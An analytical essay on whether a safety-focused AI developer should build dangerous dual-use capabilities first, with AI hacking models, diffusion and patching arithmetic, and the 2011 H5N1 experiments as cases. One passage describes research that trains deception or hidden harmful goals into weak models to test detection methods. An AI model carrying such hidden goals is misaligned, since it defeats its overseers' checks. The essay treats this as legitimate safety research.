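# Building dangerous AI capabilities first in order to prepare defences

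## The argument and its assumptions

The build-first argument is that a safety-focused AI developer should reach hazardous capabilities before others do, so that defences exist by the time those capabilities spread. People associate it most with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The capabilities in dispute are mostly dual-use, meaning that they serve both attackers and defenders. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who maintain the software and those who want to break into it. A model with enough knowledge of virology to help develop a vaccine may also be able to help develop a pathogen.

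In its strongest form, the argument is that several companies and states are building increasingly general AI systems, and that these systems gain dangerous abilities along with useful ones. No single developer can prevent this by abstaining. Somebody will therefore be the first to have a model that can, say, break into a large share of the world's computers, and for a while nobody else will have one. If the first holder is hostile or careless, everyone else will learn about the ability from the attacks. A careful first holder can hold back the model's release, measure what it can do, warn governments and give defenders access while attackers still lack it. On this view, the careful developer adds no danger that was not already coming, and gives defenders time to prepare. That time is the head start, the interval between the first developer having a capability and hostile or careless users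 having it. The head start ends through diffusion, which is the spread of the capability through rival models, theft or falling cost.

### Some security vocabulary

Much of the evidence on the argument comes from computer security, and an example can introduce the terms. Suppose that a phone's messaging app mishandles damaged pictures of a certain kind. If nobody who maintains the app knows about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maintainers have had zero days to fix it. The flaw does no harm until someone has an exploit, a working method of using it, such as a picture crafted to give the sender control of the phone. Once the maintainers learn of the flaw, they write a patch, a corrected piece of the program, and send it out as an update. The flaw usually also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone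 can refer to it by the same name. The phone stays exposed until its owner installs the update. The interval between the patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap, and it can be more dangerous than the period before anyone knew of the flaw, because an attacker can study the published patch to work out what was wrong.

Now suppose an AI model found the flaw. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of who asked, or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces), run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer then has none of those controls and cannot recall the model.

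### Where the argument comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out much of the reasoning shortly before Anthropic published its own. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a dilemma in which a developer that advances AI too fast may cause a catastrophe, while one that moves too slowly may let a less cautious developer cause it. Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers would together always have enough power to contain the incautious ones, partly by using their own AI systems, for instance to find and patch security holes.

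In a longer companion piece, Karnofsky (2022) worked this through for an imaginary company named Magma. Magma has six months to two years to prepare before anyone else is likely to deploy AI of comparable power. Its partner, an outside organisation, monitors AI projects everywhere and can censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Karnofsky assumed that Magma had this lead and that both organisations were good actors so that he could explore what they could do under those conditions. Anyone who applies the reasoning to a real company has to argue for both assumptions.

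In February 2023 he published *What AI companies can do today to help* on his blog, Cold Takes. He also advised AI companies there to avoid hype and acceleration, because he thought the world would probably be better off if very powerful AI took longer to arrive. A careful company still had to raise money, recruit and stay at the cutting edge, and he compared balancing these needs with caution to walking a tightrope. He disclosed in the post that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in it.

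Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its fullest early account of why it exists, a few weeks later. Its central claim is that useful safety research needs frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic gave several reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and correct its own answers using a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods behave as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic adds in a footnote that ordinary customer access to someone else's model is not enough for this work, so it must develop its own.

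Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that safety research of this kind might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, and it called managing these two risks a balancing act. The company promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

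This argument is similar to the build-first argument but differs from it in two ways. Being near the frontier is enough for research, but not for preparing defences, because a defender who gets an ability on the same day as the attackers has no head start. The hazards also differ. In 2023 Anthropic wrote chiefly about AI systems with goals of their own and about social disruption from rapid progress, and mentioned deliberate misuse only briefly.

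By April 2026 the stronger version of the argument was in circulation. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and restricted it to selected partners for defensive work. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the release was arguably the company's founding thesis in action, with a safety-focused laboratory meeting the most dangerous capabilities first so that it could lead the way in mitigating them. He was deeply uncomfortable with the premise that the only protection from dangerous models "is to build them first". He also pointed out that Anthropic was almost unregulated, so the outside monitor in Karnofsky's scenario had no real counterpart.

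### Three different decisions

People who discuss building dangerous capabilities first often conflate three things a developer might do, which raise different objections: find a hazard that is a by-product of general training, deliberately train or elicit a hazardous ability to study it, and withhold the result from the public.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product. According to Platformer, it came from the same general improvements that every other laboratory was pursuing, with no specialised training in hacking. This supports the build-first argument because rivals on the same path should expect to end up with the same ability. But it also weakens the argument, because a company that was making a better general-purpose model did not build a hazard in order to prepare defences, even if it later puts the hazard to good use.

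Calling dangerous capabilities a "by-product" also does not settle who is responsible for them. In the forum discussion under Anthropic's 2023 statement, one commenter argued that a company that expects larger models to surprise it should stop enlarging them until it works out how GPT-4's abilities emerged from GPT-3's. The commenter doubted that a company unable to explain its present systems could control later ones. Replying to a different commenter, a member of Anthropic's staff wrote that the company tended to expect some continuity, because even apparently sudden changes usually took a roughly tenfold increase in computing power, but that it would not rule out very abrupt jumps. This is only modestly reassuring, because AI developers were planning for tenfold increases.

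Deliberately building a dangerous AI has a respected precedent in medical research. In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Karnofsky compared it to giving mice cancer in order to learn how to cure it. Researchers would create an AI that has a hidden goal of doing harm but is too weak to succeed, then use it to test methods for catching such systems. Anthropic planned work of this sort, training traits such as deception into small models, but did not plan to do the research on models capable of serious harm.

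The limit makes sense for a trait like deceitfulness, which a researcher can put into a weak model. It helps much less when the danger is competence itself, because researchers can learn little about which flaws a strong model would find from one too weak to break into anything. Karnofsky similarly said in the same interview that testers learn little from running dangerous-capability tests on a toy model, so they need access to the most capable models. He conceded that trying to find out whether an AI is dangerous in this way could make it more dangerous.

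Withholding a model is also a separate choice, which a developer can make however the model gained its abilities. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the publicly available state of the art had narrowed. Another commenter in the Anthropic discussion ranked the options from best to worst by how much each speeds up AI development: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers. A reply in the thread rightly added that an act can be very bad even when worse ones were available.

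The secret end of that ranking is hard to reconcile with the build-first argument. A developer that tells nobody about its model may avoid spurring its rivals, but it also prepares very little, because the people who maintain the world's software cannot fix anything until they receive the model or its findings. In practice, the argument therefore leads to restricted access, where only vetted users receive the model and some of the secrecy is lost.

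### Six premises

For building first to be better than the alternatives, six things have to be true, or near enough to true.

1. Inevitability: others will reach the capability soon, whatever the careful developer does.
2. Lead: the careful developer gets there first, and by a useful margin.
3. Containment: it can hold the capability without theft or accident.
4. Conversion: defenders can turn the capability into installed defences before diffusion.
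5. Accountability: it is acceptable that this developer decides who gets access.
6. Race neutrality: building first does not bring diffusion forward by more than it gains.

The argument assumes that rivals will build the capability anyway, and that the leader is far enough ahead to prepare defences first. Evidence that rivals are close behind supports the first assumption but weakens the second. When Mythos Preview appeared, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models might need only about six months to catch up at finding bugs. If he was right, abstaining would have achieved little, but defenders had only about six months to prepare.

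People may also disagree about which developer is the careful one. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours in 2023, said that some people wanted DeepMind in front, others OpenAI and others Anthropic. He said they could not all get what they wanted, and their combined efforts might speed up the whole field without giving the safest company an advantage. Karnofsky called this a tough situation, but answered that all three might still be better than whoever would otherwise lead, and that people's judgements about which company deserved support probably had some connection to the truth. His second point makes the lead premise depend on talent and money going, on average, to the right company.

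Containment matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole system without paying for its training, and can then train away any restraint the developer built in. Karnofsky did not think security had to be perfect. Making theft slower and riskier might gain the careful developer months, which could be enough to build a better system before the thief succeeded.

Conversion depends partly on whether the stock of software flaws that AI can find is finite, which nobody knew in April 2026. In Stamos's optimistic version, AI had moved one step past human ability and faced a huge but finite stock of flaws, which defenders could work through. In his pessimistic version, every new model would uncover classes of flaw that nobody had imagined. A head start can give defenders enough time to fix a finite stock, but in the pessimistic case they would need a new head start with each release.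 Even in the optimistic case, much depends on whether the fixes are installed, as the phone with the waiting update shows.

Accountability is a different sort of premise from the rest, because someone could grant that Anthropic will keep a model safe and use it well, and still object that nobody chose Anthropic for the job. Race neutrality is probably the hardest of the six to test, because testing it requires knowing how fast rivals would have moved if the careful developer had stayed out.

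### What a critic can prefer

A critic of building first may want nobody to build the capability, at least for now. In Karnofsky's 2023 interview, Wiblin raised the idea that companies should not train dangerous models they cannot secure. Karnofsky replied that this was not much of a plan unless everyone in the world agreed to it for good. Supporters of a pause have since tried to describe an agreement that could work. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explains his "Plan A", in which the United States and China negotiate a slowdown. AI would still advance quickly under this plan, and he pictures just 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan directly challenges the assumption that someone will inevitably build the capability, because it depends on governments being able to change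 how rivals behave.

Others would accept building the capability but put a public body in charge of it, either a national project or an international agency. This most directly addresses accountability, and a state may also guard secrets better than a technology company. Wiblin suggested moving the training of powerful models inside the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. Karnofsky answered that if the agency could keep a model secure, a company could probably learn to do the same with enough effort. He may be right about security, but a private company would still be deciding who gets access. Public control also has a drawback in the hacking case, because an intelligence service that breaks into foreign computers has reasons to leave some flaws unpatched.

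The remaining option is to give the capability to everyone at once. No firm acts as gatekeeper, there is nothing to steal, and small organisations that would never be chosen as vetted partners can start defending themselves on the first day. But defenders lose their head start, so the option suits someone who believes that they will adopt a new tool at least as fast as attackers. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, rejected access for everyone as a general rule. He expected it to add to hype and acceleration and to make safety standards harder to enforce, and he thought that AI systems might eventually become more powerful than nuclear weapons.

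### The objection from incentives

Andy Matuschak sharply criticised Anthropic's position within weeks of its publication, in a note headed *Anthropic* and last updated in April 2023. He complained that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders, employees and former employees, or of the organisation itself. He argued that all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. He found no account of how the company's actions would affect other laboratories, or why those laboratories would take notice of its safety work. He thought the statement ignored the risk of "bad people doing bad things", which worried him more at the time than AI systems going wrong by themselves. He also asked why people should not call for a complete halt to Anthropic's work.

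His note also quotes Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the plan depended on trust in Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, he wrote, all that remained was one more competitor in an arms race.

This is a mostly fair reading of the 2023 document. Anthropic did warn that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, and it mentioned that its concerns shaped its governance and hiring. But it did not explain what would keep it from behaving like the other companies in such a race.

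The best reply to the question about a halt came two years later from Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he rejected the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every party would like to slow down but none dares to go first. He said that too many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would find it easier to hire. He expected that if everyone in the world who shared his fears left the industry, the loss of talent would slow progress slightly. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but he still thought that the exit would do more harm than good.

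Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in it, so his confidence should count for less than his reasons. Those reasons give good support to the claim that dangerous capabilities are inevitable, and they explain why one company's withdrawal might achieve little. They are much less relevant to how Anthropic's arrival and continued presence affect the pace of other companies, which was the other half of Matuschak's complaint, and they don't address Anthropic's own incentives.

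In February 2023, Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that a company can adopt a legal form that frees its directors from putting shareholders first, choose investors and employees who will accept costly decisions, and state in advance when it would stop building more powerful models. He thought that such commitments should generally not be binding, since nobody can predict the future well enough to write binding ones. This is sensible, but it leaves a company free to drop its commitment when it is most tempted to.

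He also suggested that when a company presents a decision as good for humanity, outsiders should ask whether a wish to succeed commercially would have justified the same decision. Building the most capable model first does badly on this test, because any AI company would like to do it. The build-first argument may still be right, but building first is not evidence of good motives. Holding back a finished model that customers would pay for is better evidence, though critics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings about their own products are a form of marketing, as Platformer noted when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

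## When a head start reduces harm: a simple model

A head start reduces harm only if defenders finish preparing their defences before it ends. Whether they do depends on how long the dangerous capability takes to spread and how long the defences take to prepare.

### Why capabilities appear first at large developers

The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance has been falling for years. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this to explain why the biggest developers usually reach new capabilities first, and why others can reach the same capabilities before long.

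In the model, i dollars buy h(i) computing operations, and b operations produce performance a(b), so a developer who spends i dollars gets performance a(h(i)). Better chips raise h and better algorithms raise a, so the same money buys more performance each year.

As a result, any fixed level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any fixed budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a model has to reach a certain level of performance before it can break into a bank. The developer that spends the most gets there first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual with a small budget. By then, that first developer has a much stronger model.

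One of their examples is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If hacking ability got cheaper at the same pace, a developer with half the leader's budget would be about six months behind, and one with a tenth of it about 21 months behind. These estimates are very rough, because the cost of hacking ability may follow a different trend. A rival with the same budget would also have no cost disadvantage. The measured gaps between particular models in 2026 are better evidence.

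The largest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else and have become reluctant to publish their best algorithms, both of which lengthen the gap. A developer that publishes its model's weights ends the gap at once. Some dangerous tools may also need little computing from the start, in which case a large budget gives little or no head start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3.

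Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". They warn that a developer may not notice everything its model can do, in which case the public may discover an ability at the same time as attackers. In their conclusion, they start the period when the developer discloses the capability, which is the better measure for everyone outside the company. If a developer has a six-month lead and spends two months testing in private, software maintainers have four months to prepare.

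The performance effect gives defenders a second advantage. When weaker copies of a model spread, the leading developer should have a better model, which it can use to look for flaws that the copies might exploit. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always works. If models reach a point where extra performance has little practical use, the followers catch up, although the leader can still run more copies. Some fields may also favour the attacker however far ahead the leader is. For example, an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

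### Defence time

In computer security, defence time has four parts:

defence time = finding + confirming + fixing + installing

Someone has to find the flaw, confirm it is real and worth fixing, write a patch that does not break anything else, and install it on the machines that need it. If all of this takes less time than the head start, attackers who later find the flaw gain nothing from it.

A single flaw may go through these stages in days, but when there are thousands, the slowest stage limits how many get fixed each month. Suppose a model finds 1,000 real flaws a month in programs whose maintainers can confirm and fix 200 a month. After six months, the maintainers have fixed 1,200 flaws and have 4,800 waiting, and a model that found flaws faster would only add to the backlog.

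*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than defending a whole system. An attacker can work alone with one flaw, but fixing that flaw everywhere requires the finder, the maintainer and the owner of each machine to act in turn.

A simple formula gives the result of all this work at the moment of diffusion:

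share of attackers' future flaws closed = f × r × d

Defenders are first to find a share f of the flaws that attackers would later find. Maintainers fix a share r of those in time, and owners install the fix on a share d of the affected systems. With the invented values f = 0.6, r = 0.5 and d = 0.7, defenders have closed 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%, of what attackers would have found.

A better model mainly raises f. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.9 gives a result of 0.315, but the result is 0.378 if maintainers raise r to 0.9 instead. The result can never exceed the smallest of the three numbers. Even if a model found every flaw, the result would be only 0.35. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, has since produced real figures for repair.

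During the patch gap, a patch that nobody installs may be worse than no patch at all. The formula treats it as merely useless, so it can understate the damage from a low d.

### What building first can cost

We can compare the benefit with the risks on a scale where 100 units is the harm attackers would do after diffusion if nobody had prepared. If harm falls in proportion to the flaws closed, the defenders in the example prevent 21 units of that harm.

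Two possible harms reduce this benefit. First, the model may leak before the defences are ready. A leak would do more harm than ordinary diffusion, because attackers would have the model while almost everyone was unprepared. If that harm is 150, a 5% chance of a leak adds an expected harm of 7.5. Second, building the model may spur rivals, so that diffusion comes sooner. If this adds another 10, the remaining benefit is 21 − 7.5 − 10 = 3.5.

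| Illustrative case | Harm prevented | Cost of leak risk | Cost of acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 21 | 7.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Defenders find more (f = 0.9) | 31.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Maintainers fix more (r = 0.9) | 37.8 | 7.5 | 10 | 20.3 |
| Leak chance of 10% | 21 | 15 | 10 | −4 |

With the starting numbers, building first is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below about 7%. If maintainers fix 90% of what defenders find, that threshold rises to about 18%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a leak to within a few percentage points, so an argument for building first is much more reliable if it depends on fast repair rather than a precise belief about security.

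The model assumes that harm falls in proportion to the number of flaws closed, but it could fall by less or more. An attacker who needs only one flaw may do almost as much damage with 79% of the flaws as with all of them. But some attacks need several flaws in a row, and Platformer reported that Anthropic's researchers had said publicly that Mythos Preview might chain five together. If defenders have a 21% chance of having closed each flaw in a given chain of five, independently of the others, they have about a 69% chance of having broken that chain, though the attacker may find another.

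All these figures also depend on what would have happened otherwise. The build-first argument assumes that another developer would have built the capability first, but that developer might also have restricted access. If there is an even chance that it would have done so and helped defenders equally well, building first adds only half of the 21 points. With the downsides unchanged, the result is −7.

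The added risks of building first also have to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. If the other developer's security would have been just as bad, only the extra chance of a leak counts against the careful developer. If both end up with the capability, there is still some extra chance because thieves have two targets. Someone who thinks nobody else would have built it has to use a baseline without the 100 points of harm, which leaves nothing for building first to prevent.

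### Whether the flaws run out

The value of f depends on how many flaws there are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding them. In their model a defender's software contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the attacker can expect to have:

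A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws, because the two sides rarely found the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. So better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions and compare it to a border wall. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful as half of one.

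This suggests another reason to want a head start. If defenders can find 90 of the 100 flaws before attackers have the tool, they skip the dangerous middle of the process. Attackers who later find 50 flaws will be able to use only 5 of them.

However, the model assumes that defenders close every flaw they find. In the terms of the earlier formula, r and d are both 1, and f is D/N. If repair is slower, the attacker has A × (1 − r × d × D/N) usable flaws, counting a flaw that remains open on 30% of systems as 0.3 of a flaw. If defenders fix half of the flaws they find (r = 0.5) and update 70% of systems (d = 0.7), the attacker has about 41 usable flaws when each side finds 50, and 65 when each side finds all 100. Better tools on both sides then keep helping the attacker until there are no flaws left to find. The attacker's total starts to fall before that point only if r × d exceeds one half,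 and in this example it is 0.35.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws. But programmers add them constantly, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. A thorough model could help, since programmers can run it on new code before they release it.

In April 2026, Alex Stamos described two scenarios that amount to different assumptions about N. In the first, the stock of flaws is huge but finite, so N stays constant and every repair leaves fewer flaws to fix. In the second, every new model reveals new classes of flaw. A defender who has found 90 of 100 flaws may then learn from the next model that there were 500, which lowers f from 0.9 to 0.18. The old repairs still protect against the old model, but they do much less against the new one.

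### How often two people find the same flaw

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds. If so, f is tiny, and defenders who look for flaws barely reduce what attackers can do. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for low levels of effort but disagree with him about what happens when the effort grows.

The best evidence comes from studies of rediscovery, which happens when a second party independently finds the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often different people reported the same flaw in four pieces of software, focusing on serious flaws. In Google's Chrome browser, 195 of 1,798 flaws (10.8%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 14% in the Firefox browser and 21.9% in the Android phone system. In the encryption library OpenSSL it was only about 3%,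 from a sample of 57. The overall rate was 12.7%, above earlier estimates of about 1% to 9%. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted that the first version of their study had counted some duplicates produced by Google's automatic testing system. They also withdrew a claim about the National Security Agency's secret stock of flaws. The figures above come from the revised version, for which they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand.

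*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave a much lower estimate in the same year. They studied a private collection of zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, they found that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before someone found and patched them. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer, and that severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones.

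The two groups disagree largely because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues looked at software flaws that people had reported to the makers, often after searching with similar tools. They could count a second report only until the patch became public, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Ablon and Bogart looked at flaws that their holders had kept secret, and checked whether the public learned of them later. Both groups would miss an attacker who finds a flaw and tells nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this problem with the RAND study (the VEP is the American government's procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose). Critics of official secrecy mostly want to know how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw, which a count of public discoveries does not measure.

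Either set of numbers would weaken the build-first argument if it also held for AI. If two people search at random and 5% of the flaws one finds are also found by the other, the total number of flaws is about twenty times the number the second person found. And if f were 0.127, with r and d as in the worked example, defenders would close only about 4% of the flaws attackers would later find, which would not outweigh either of the two drawbacks.

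But AI may change both the amount of searching and the overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people who search in their own ways, which would favour defenders. The older data show signs of this. Herr and colleagues counted two parties finding a flaw with the same automatic tool as a genuine rediscovery, because attackers can use a widely available tool too. They also mention Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for about two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

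An attacker who runs an open-weight model in the autumn may therefore find much of what a defender found with a similar model in the spring. This is probably the most important assumption behind a high f, and the 2017 studies cannot test it.

### Policies for using the time

Several policy proposals start from the idea that dangerous capabilities will spread and that people should use the time before then to prepare. Not all of them require a safety-focused company to build the capability first.

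The broadest of these is adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability while taking the capability's spread as fixed. The paper contrasts adaptation with measures that change what AI systems can do or who can use them. Those measures get harder to enforce as the number of developers grows. Climate policy has a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

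Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or put misleading documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less (remedy). In biology, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the knowledge to do so is widespread.

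The formula for closed flaws covers only one kind of defence. Another kind, remedies, reduces the 100 points of harm. If hospitals and power companies had backups and repair plans good enough to halve the damage from a break-in, these would prevent more harm than the 21 points in the example, and would also help against a leaked model. Hospitals and power companies could start on them without waiting for a new model. The best argument for building first is that measuring what the model can do would give them a better idea of what to prepare for.

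Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the period between the first developer reaching a capability and the capability becoming widely available. She argued against relying on permanent restrictions on who can have dangerous AI, because either falling costs would make them ineffective or governments would need very intrusive controls to maintain them. The buffer is almost the same as a head start, but it exists no matter who the first developer is. A government could use it even if the leading company cared little about safety, as long as the company had to share what it knew.

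The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, made a more specific proposal in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Under what it calls differential access, developers give defenders earlier or better access to AI hacking abilities than other users get. Developers could release less dangerous tools to everyone and give defenders extra help. They would give only a few vetted users access to the most dangerous tools. In the formula, early access mostly raises f. It raises r and d only if the defenders also get people and money for repairs, and a small volunteer project may have neither.

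These proposals are related to differential technological development, an older idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. He suggested slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for research funders and governments, who would try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. A vaccine, for instance, is more useful if it exists before the disease spreads.

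This principle is hard to apply to a dual-use model, because the same model is both the protective technology and the dangerous one. A developer can separate the two only by choosing who may use the model and by paying for repairs, and it can no longer separate them if the weights leak.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called "d/acc" in 2023. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He wanted people to speed up protective technologies that work without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. Secure software that anyone can install fits this aim well, but a powerful model that one company lends to defenders it chooses does not, even if the company chooses wisely.

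## The bird flu experiments of 2011 and the dispute over making a pathogen to prepare for it

Virologists argued about whether to create a hazard in order to prepare for it well before AI developers did. In 2011, two research groups gave a deadly bird flu virus the ability to spread easily between mammals, which it did not have in nature. They wanted health authorities to be able to recognise the danger if the virus ever developed that ability by itself.

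According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people it infected in the early 2000s but rarely passed from one person to another. The true death rate may have been lower, because doctors are less likely to test people with mild infections. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo looked for genetic changes that would let the virus spread, which laboratories that monitor flu could then watch for in samples from birds and patients. Both groups produced viruses that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for humans. Such work, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, is called gain-of-function research.

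In AI, the inevitability premise rests on what rival developers are building, but in the bird flu case it rested on the fear that a similar virus would evolve naturally. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though no single strain had all of them, which could mean that bird flu was already on its way to spreading between people. But nobody could say whether H5N1 would take a year or a century to combine those mutations, or if it ever would, whereas outsiders can follow a rival AI company's progress through the models it releases.

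The simple model's invented figures, 21 points of harm prevented against 7.5 for the risk of a leak, were based on the assumption that the capability would certainly spread. If nature has only a 10% chance of producing the pandemic strain, preparation prevents 2.1 points of harm on average, while the leak risk remains 7.5. Even assuming the experiment has no effect on other laboratories, it is worthwhile only if the chance of the strain arising naturally is above about 36%.

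Two groups had also independently reached similar results at about the same time, which was some evidence that if one had abstained, the other would have gone ahead. However, *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces both studies to a single award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, so the NIH could have stopped both.

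### Publication and the voluntary pause

Fouchier presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted it to the journal *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended against publishing the papers as they stood. It feared that the details, including the specific genetic changes, would help someone make a weapon.

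The monitoring laboratories needed to know those same genetic changes. Officials considered giving the details only to scientists with a good reason to have them, but found no workable way to do it. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions, and both journals published the papers in full that year.

In early 2012, an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The pause lasted more than eight months. The field was small enough for its leading members to agree to stop, which makes it harder to claim that someone would have done the work anyway.

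But interest in such experiments grew afterwards. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes letters in which 22 virologists proposed similar work on H7N9, another deadly bird flu, for similar reasons. No international rules governed whether such projects should go ahead. The proposals are weak evidence against race neutrality. The H5N1 results may have encouraged them, but H7N9 had recently begun to infect people, and virologists would have wanted to study it anyway.

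### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

The main dispute was over containment. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated how many people this kind of research could be expected to kill. Their calculation has three factors:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Records from American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, suggested about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Multiplying these gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

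The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of the rest of the calculation. The pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so at the higher probability of 0.1%, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. At 0.01%, the bottom of the range is 200. A second set of records, from the American institute for infectious diseases, gave a higher risk of 0.05% to 0.6% for each worker per year.

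The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how deadly the virus would be in people. The highest death toll is 700 times the lowest, while the probabilities differ only tenfold. *A Plea for Caution*, an objection from February 2012, assumed that Fouchier's virus had remained highly virulent in ferrets. Fouchier's paper in *Science* later that year reported that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died. This makes the highest death tolls less likely, although ferrets are an imperfect guide to people.

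Fouchier replied with a calculation that used the same starting data but adjusted for the special precautions in his own laboratory. He concluded that his research would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate amounts to once every 10,000 years, which is 3.3 million times as often.

The two sides disagree about how far extra precautions reduce the chance that a virus escapes and spreads. The number of deaths has almost no bearing on the disagreement, because even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's probability would give an expected toll of about 0.04 deaths a year. Three precautions that each cut the risk 150-fold would be enough to explain the gap between the two estimates, if they fail independently.

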